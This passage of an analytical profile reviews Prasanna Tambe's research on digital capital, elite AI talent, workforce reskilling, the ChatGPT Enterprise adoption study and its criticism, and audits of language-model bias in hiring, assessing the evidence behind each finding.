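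The method also depends on share prices reflecting the value of a firm's assets. Neil Thompson of MIT questioned this at the June 2021 seminar of the Luohan Academy, a research institute in Hangzhou. According to the academy's recap, he asked why one should treat stock prices as the market value of digital capital rather than as a result of supply and demand for shares. Shang-Jin Wei of Columbia Business School asked how changing market structure and growing globalization affect the measurement. The recap doesn't include Brynjolfsson's replies.

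The paper contains a partial answer to Thompson. Tambe and colleagues accept that the link between share prices and investment may fail from year to year, but they rely on Hall's finding that it held reasonably well over the second half of the twentieth century. They also argue that the dot-com bust removed the effect of any mispricing by investors. This defense is stronger for the long trend than for the boom. They estimate that the quantity of digital capital grew especially fast during the boom and then fell for a few years. Firms did lay off technical staff, but the equations would give a fall even without layoffs. If the value of digital capital at the firm with 110 units dropped to 90, the method with *a* = 2 would put its new quantity at 103, even if nothing at the firm had changed.

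Wei's question about market structure is again about market power, which the paper does not test for directly. Globalization is another difficulty, because share prices reflect a company's worldwide profits while the LinkedIn series covers IT workers in the United States. If a company earns more abroad without adding programmers at home, each American programmer will appear to be associated with more market value.

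The 8% and 25% figures are therefore best read as estimates of the unrecorded value that accompanies IT workers. Digital capital is probably a large part of that value, given how much firms spend on training and reorganization, but the method cannot separate digital capital from market power.

### From superstars to invisible assets

The project's emphasis has changed more than once. In a July 2019 version, *IT, AI and the Growth of Intangible Capital*, Tambe, Hitt and colleagues (2019) estimated the unrecorded capital at about 25% of total assets and wrote more about AI. They found that this capital seemed to lose value faster as AI spread, and that AI was associated with high market values before it was associated with higher revenue or productivity. Neither result is among the main findings of the 2020 paper.

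The current revision is called *Invisible Assets, Visible Concentration: 30 Years of Digital Capital Accumulation in U.S. Firms*. Tambe listed it as "under minor revisions" in April 2026. The new title emphasizes concentration instead of superstar firms, which suits the evidence because the rise in Gini coefficients doesn't depend on ranking firms by their final value. Whether the estimates have changed is not yet public. Tambe's *Papers* page still has the old title and a link to the Brookings version.

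### Does AI's value lie in capital or in people?

The panel ends in 2016, years before ChatGPT, so its estimates can't settle how much AI adds to firms. Rock's slides include early evidence of high prices but low quantities for AI-related digital capital. In terms of the two equations, investors already valued this capital well above its cost, but firms had built little of it. With *a* = 3, a firm that increased a small stock by half in one year would have a *q* of 2.5. One would expect this pattern at the start of a long build-up, but also in a bubble.

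Rock, Tambe and Wang examined the role of capital in *Deep Capital for Deep Learning*, which they presented at a conference in 2022. It is still a working paper, and its results have not been published. There is more evidence on whether much of the value comes instead with the people a firm hires.

Tambe is a coauthor of *Elite Talent and Firm Productivity in the Age of AI* (Baviskar, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a draft paper about people who trained under leading AI scientists. Tambe and his coauthors picked about 2,000 scientists whose publications were among the most cited in ten fields of AI. They then traced about 22,000 of these scientists' graduate students and postdoctoral researchers who sought work in the United States, and matched them to publicly traded firms.

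Firms that hired more of these graduates produced more from the same capital, labor and research spending. The elasticity ranged from 0.062 to 0.13, depending on the industry and the delay. Baviskar and colleagues describe this as a gain of 6.2–13% when a firm doubles its number of elite graduates, but these elasticities imply a gain of about 4–9%. They also write that the gains were larger in information services than in manufacturing, but their table shows a smaller elasticity for information services (0.086) than for manufacturing (0.130).

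The share of these graduates in industry who worked at big tech firms roughly doubled, from about 10% in 2010 to 21% in 2023. About four in five still worked elsewhere in 2023, which leaves room for AI expertise to spread.

The estimates do not show that the graduates caused the gains. As Baviskar and colleagues acknowledge, a firm that expects to become more productive may recruit elite talent in advance, and a good manager may both hire and run the firm well. They also use a stronger design that compares firms with similar ones before and after an event, but that event is a firm's first AI patent, not its first elite hire. They cite an earlier study by Babina and colleagues that linked hiring AI workers to growth in output and AI patents but found no significant effect on productivity. Perhaps only the most advanced training matters, or perhaps firms that can attract people with that training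 differ from others in ways that the controls miss.

People and capital are also hard to separate because people build the capital. In the 2020 paper, Tambe and colleagues found that firms with both many IT workers and a highly skilled workforce had the most digital capital per employee, and this held with firm fixed effects. An elite graduate who spends three years building a forecasting system for a retailer contributes her general knowledge of machine learning, which remains hers, and a working system that the retailer owns. The regression on elite talent has no separate term for digital capital, so its estimate of the value of elite talent includes both.

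If the retailer's productivity fell after she left, that would suggest the value lay mostly in her, whereas if it held up, she had probably turned much of what she knew into capital. The productivity estimates can't distinguish these cases because they use the cumulative number of graduates a firm has hired, which doesn't fall when one leaves. In their analysis of patents, Baviskar and colleagues also counted the graduates still employed at each firm. Using that count in the productivity equation would be a first step toward separating the two.

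## What has Tambe found and argued about AI at work?

Tambe's earlier studies mostly looked for technical skill among a firm's IT workers. In *Reskilling the Workforce for AI*, a *Management Science* article, he argues that firms get the most from AI when people outside IT can use it too. To do so, they need algorithmic literacy, the ability to use and judge algorithms in their own field. A nurse has it if she can work with a program that predicts which patients will get worse and can tell when a prediction makes no sense for a particular patient.

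His argument starts from the inefficiency of keeping the two kinds of knowledge apart. If only the data team understands the program, a nurse has to explain her problem to an analyst, wait for a new version, and explain again when it misses something. In *Workforce Reskilling for AI*, the accepted draft of the article, Tambe (2025) compares the change to the end of the typing pool. Firms once had departments that only typed, until typing became part of the job for the people writing the documents.

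Specialists still do most of the work with databases, which return what somebody stored in them. An AI system instead produces a recommendation, and somebody who knows the field has to decide whether to follow it. A radiologist who doesn't understand how a diagnostic model works may trust it too much or dismiss a correct finding.

A central team of specialists is cheaper to run and keeps methods consistent, while spreading the skills across departments takes a lot of training and may leave each department doing things its own way. Tambe also notes that in a field such as translation, the algorithm may replace the expert's knowledge instead of adding to it.

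### Job listings and share prices

Tambe studied about 61 million American job listings from January 2014 to June 2016 to see what employers wanted. By 2016, only a third of the listings that included AI or data science skills were for IT jobs. When employers asked for these skills, they were also more likely to ask for knowledge of a particular field, even among jobs with the same title. They most often asked for both in jobs that involved making decisions and presenting results. *Reskilling the Workforce for AI*, a summary that the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative produced with the help of generative AI, quotes Tambe as saying that AI "is becoming like Excel."

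Job listings may name skills that employers want but don't get, so he also examined the skills that workers at public companies reported between 2015 and 2021. He took the occupations that demand the most specialized knowledge and decision-making, and calculated the share of each firm's workers in them who had AI or data science skills. Skills with "no-code" tools, which let people analyze data without programming, were especially likely to spread to workers who make decisions. The draft's abstract extends this finding to tools based on language models, which is plausible, but the workforce data end before ChatGPT was released.

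He then tested whether investors put a higher value on firms that spread the skills:

log *V*<sub>it</sub> = 0.048 log *A*<sub>it</sub> + 0.005 *S*<sub>it</sub> log *A*<sub>it</sub> + controls

*V* is the market value of firm *i* in year *t*, and *A* is the quantity of AI and data science skills among its IT workers, which stands in for its investment in algorithms. *S* measures how far the skills have spread to experts in other fields. It is 0 for an average firm and 1 for a firm one standard deviation above average. An investment 10% larger went with about 0.46% more market value at an average firm and about 0.51% more at a firm with an *S* of 1. Tambe describes the extra value as 15%, but these coefficients imply something nearer 10%.

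With firm fixed effects, the relationship disappears. Tambe suggests that seven years is a short period and that firms change their mix of skills slowly. He may be right, but the same result would appear if the firms that spread AI skills were simply better run. Two of his other results count against that explanation. He found no similar pattern for investment in databases or networks, and a weaker one when he counted AI skills in jobs with little decision-making. Wealth or good management alone should have produced similar patterns in those cases too. The tests do less to rule out the possibility that the relationship comes from firms whose products depend on AI. Investors may value those firms highly for their products, while their staff pick up AI skills in the course of their work.

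For AI alone, the estimated extra value from spreading the skills was negative in 2015–2017 and positive in 2018–2021. Tambe attributes this change to the technological frontier moving from data science to AI. Overall, he has good evidence that employers wanted these skills outside IT, but much weaker evidence that spreading them makes a firm more valuable.

### Inside ChatGPT Enterprise

Tambe's part-time role at OpenAI gave him access to records of actual AI use, which profiles listing workers' skills don't provide. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a working paper he wrote with Chatterji, Holtz and others, examines which firms adopt ChatGPT Enterprise, which workers use it and for what tasks. ChatGPT Enterprise is a version of ChatGPT that organizations buy and manage for their staff. The records cover organizations that adopted it between January 2024 and March 2026. Software classified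 the messages, and no researcher read individual customers' messages for the study.

They measured growth in output tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces. Monthly output grew about sevenfold from June 2025 to March 2026. Among organizations that had already adopted by June 2025, it grew nearly fourfold. If total output in June was 1 unit, it rose by 6 units, about 3 of them from the earlier adopters. So roughly half the growth came from existing customers using the product more. Use accelerated in early 2026 among both old and new customers, which suggests a common cause, such as a better product, in addition to firms gradually learning what to do with it.

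Chatterji and colleagues matched accounts to the financial records of American public companies to see which firms adopt. The median adopter had 2,934 employees and revenue of about $2.3 billion in 2024, while the median for other public companies was 424 employees and $210 million. Firms in the top 5% by revenue were 9.8 percentage points more likely to adopt than the rest. Among adopters, though, larger firms used it less per employee.

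Adopters had also spent more in earlier years on research and development (R&D), on software, and on selling, general and administrative costs. Economists use this last category, a broad measure of overhead, as a rough proxy for investment in a firm's organization. Their higher spending fits Tambe's long-standing view that technology needs complementary investment. Chatterji and colleagues call the link between adoption and overhead the strongest and most robust of the three. However, it loses statistical significance when they exclude technology and research-intensive industries, while the smaller link with R&D remains significant. The evidence that adopters had invested more in their organization is therefore weaker than the evidence that they were large and did more research.

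The analysis of workers covered 1,764 organizations and 17.4 million messages, measured six months after each organization's adoption. At the average firm, engineers and other technical staff made up only about 11% of weekly users, and managers and directors about 24%. Early-career workers were about 7% of users, but they sent about eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at the same firm. Managers and executives sent fewer than average.

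OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026), the company's own presentation of the results, contrasts this pattern with surveys that found more AI use among leaders. Both findings could be true, because the study counts messages from people who used ChatGPT that week. It lacks the total number of employees in each role, so it can't show what share of executives or junior staff use ChatGPT at all. OpenAI also suggests that early-career workers may have a comparative advantage in using AI. The paper is more careful, and warns that the number of messages is not a complete measure of economic importance. For example, one message a director sends before a large decision may matter more than the twenty a junior analyst sends to draft a memo.

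To study tasks, they used a smaller sample of 973 organizations and 8.7 million messages, and software sorted the messages into 60 categories. More than half of weekly users wrote documentation or other technical text, and nearly half did technical digital work. Many also drafted messages, looked up facts, did research, planned, analyzed data or worked on legal and financial questions. People tried tasks that suited their jobs, so financial tasks were more common in finance and insurance. But in every industry, a few tasks such as writing and communication made up much of the volume.

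The records leave out personal accounts, other companies' AI products and tools that firms build for themselves. A "non-adopter" is a firm that the researchers could not match to a ChatGPT Enterprise account, and it may use a rival's product heavily. If the firms misclassified this way are also large and research-intensive, the real differences between firms that use AI and firms that don't are bigger than the study found. Job titles are also missing for many users. The findings have become dated quickly. ChatGPT produced most of the output in the study, but OpenAI says that by June 2026 its agent Codex produced 64% of the combined total.

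### Does the study show that AI pays?

The study drew criticism as soon as it appeared. In the Fortune newsletter *OpenAI’s 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn’t address the biggest question*, Forlini (2026) pointed to a table showing no statistically significant link between a firm's revenue per employee and how much its staff used ChatGPT. She concluded that nobody yet knows whether AI helps companies make more money.

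Her conclusion may be right, but the table can't support it because the revenue figures predate the ChatGPT use. The regression compares a firm's use in 2025, for example, with its revenue per employee in 2024. It tests whether firms with higher revenue go on to use ChatGPT more, and use in 2025 cannot have raised revenue in 2024. Fortune later amended the newsletter to make this timing clear. The estimates are also imprecise. For messages per employee, the coefficient was 0.062 with a standard error of 0.044, which is compatible with a moderate positive link or with none.

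The paper also compares firms' revenue and market value per employee in 2025. Firms that used ChatGPT heavily did better on both, and the difference remained after adjusting for industry and size, especially for market value. But as Forlini notes, the most successful firms may simply have the most to spend on AI. A difference-in-differences comparison of revenue before and after adoption would be a better test, but a year or two might be too short, since the benefits of digital capital seem to take years to appear in full.

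Forlini also objected that OpenAI had paid the paper's two academic authors, Tambe and David Holtz of Columbia Business School. The other three authors are OpenAI employees. She wondered whether the academics had found more than they published, but offered no evidence that anyone had suppressed a result. The paper's first page discloses that both men worked on it as "paid contractors for OpenAI," though that doesn't establish whether they left out findings.

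The text is somewhat reassuring, because Chatterji and colleagues say their task data do not measure productivity and warn against treating rapid adoption as proof of a productivity transformation. OpenAI uses the results more freely, as part of what it calls a "practical enterprise agenda," and invites customers to compare themselves with its heaviest users. The researchers used only a random sample of the public companies they had matched, to avoid revealing sensitive information about OpenAI's business. Outsiders can't check the analysis without the company's records, which would be a weakness even if nobody had paid the academics.

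### Algorithms that judge people

Tambe's work on AI in human resources is older than ChatGPT. In a 2019 article in California Management Review, he, Peter Cappelli and Valery Yakubovich described four problems with using data science to manage people:

- Good performance is hard to define, and one person's work is hard to separate from her team's.
- Most employers have little data, especially on rare events such as dismissals.
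- Decisions about people have to be fair and lawful, and somebody has to be able to explain them.
- Employees may resent the algorithm or learn to game it.

They recommended looking for causes instead of mere correlations, running experiments and giving employees a say in how the system works.

Language models ease the shortage of data because they are already trained, so even a small firm can use one to rate résumés. But the firm has little idea what the model has learned about race and gender. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), including Tambe and the legal scholar Aziz Huq, proposed testing models with correspondence experiments, which researchers have long used on human employers. The experimenter changes the name and other details that suggest an applicant's race or gender but keeps the qualifications the same. The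 qualifications therefore can't explain an average change in the ratings, which makes the audit better evidence of cause and effect than comparisons between firms.

The team applied the method to applications for teaching jobs in a large American school district and found moderate race and gender differences. The models slightly favored women and nonwhite candidates. The pattern largely held when the researchers changed the application materials or the wording of the task.

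The models in that audit date from April 2024 or earlier, so the results may not hold for newer ones. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), an audit of 14 models, found that the direction of bias had changed from one generation to the next. OpenAI's models favored white candidates by 2.12 percentage points in 2023, favored Black candidates by 0.61 points in 2024, and showed no gap in 2026. An employer would need to repeat the test whenever it changes models. A model that passes may still be bad at picking employees, since equal treatment of names doesn't show that high scorers do the job well.

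### Managers, accountability and jobs

Tambe has also written about why AI investment is hard to measure. Much AI software is free, so it leaves no record of a purchase, and surveys of the computers a firm owns miss the computing power it rents. He therefore counts skilled workers, as he did in his earlier research. In *Measuring AI Inputs*, Tambe (2024) asks why some firms are better at producing and using AI. He puts more weight on the assets that firms accumulate, and doubts that a company such as Google owes its success to some "secret sauce."

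In *Managers and Executives Disagree on AI—and It’s Costing Companies*, an April 2026 Harvard Business Review article, Korst, Puntoni and Tambe report that senior executives at large American firms tend to be optimistic about AI's returns, while the middle managers who have to make it work see lower returns and are more cautious. They attribute the gap to differences in roles, time horizons and experience with AI. According to Schachter (2026), in *AI implementation is suffering because top executives and middle managers aren’t aligned*, the article draws on three years of tracking AI adoption, and Jeremy Korst runs a consultancy on AI transformation.

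Korst and colleagues hold executives responsible for closing the gap. The National CIO Review's *Middle Management As The Front Line Of AI Transformation* lists their recommendations, which include involving managers in planning, reducing their workload before asking more of them and measuring people's confidence and capability as well as their use of AI. The last is sensible because a firm may send millions of messages without getting better at anything, and the ChatGPT study could not show whether firms had improved. The difference of opinion alone doesn't establish whether managers or executives are right. Managers may see problems that executives miss, or they may notice the early drawbacks before the benefits arrive.

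Tambe discussed how AI is changing workflows, accountability and productivity in the October 2026 Knowledge at Wharton podcast. In the reskilling draft, he suggests that firms may need to give more authority to people who understand both the work and the algorithm, so that they can experiment without waiting for a technical team. He adds that firms may need new ways to review algorithmic decisions and clear rules for when a person should overrule them. He leaves open who in the firm should be responsible for this oversight.

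Tambe has been cautious in his claims about job loss. In a 2024 article for MIT Sloan Management Review, he, Cappelli and Yakubovich argued that organizations would find it hard to do without people even as language models improved. The reskilling draft describes AI as likely to create new kinds of jobs as well as displace workers. In February 2025 he saw limited evidence of broad effects on the labor market, citing a 2022 study of job vacancies. That study appeared before ChatGPT, so it can't settle how language models will affect employment.
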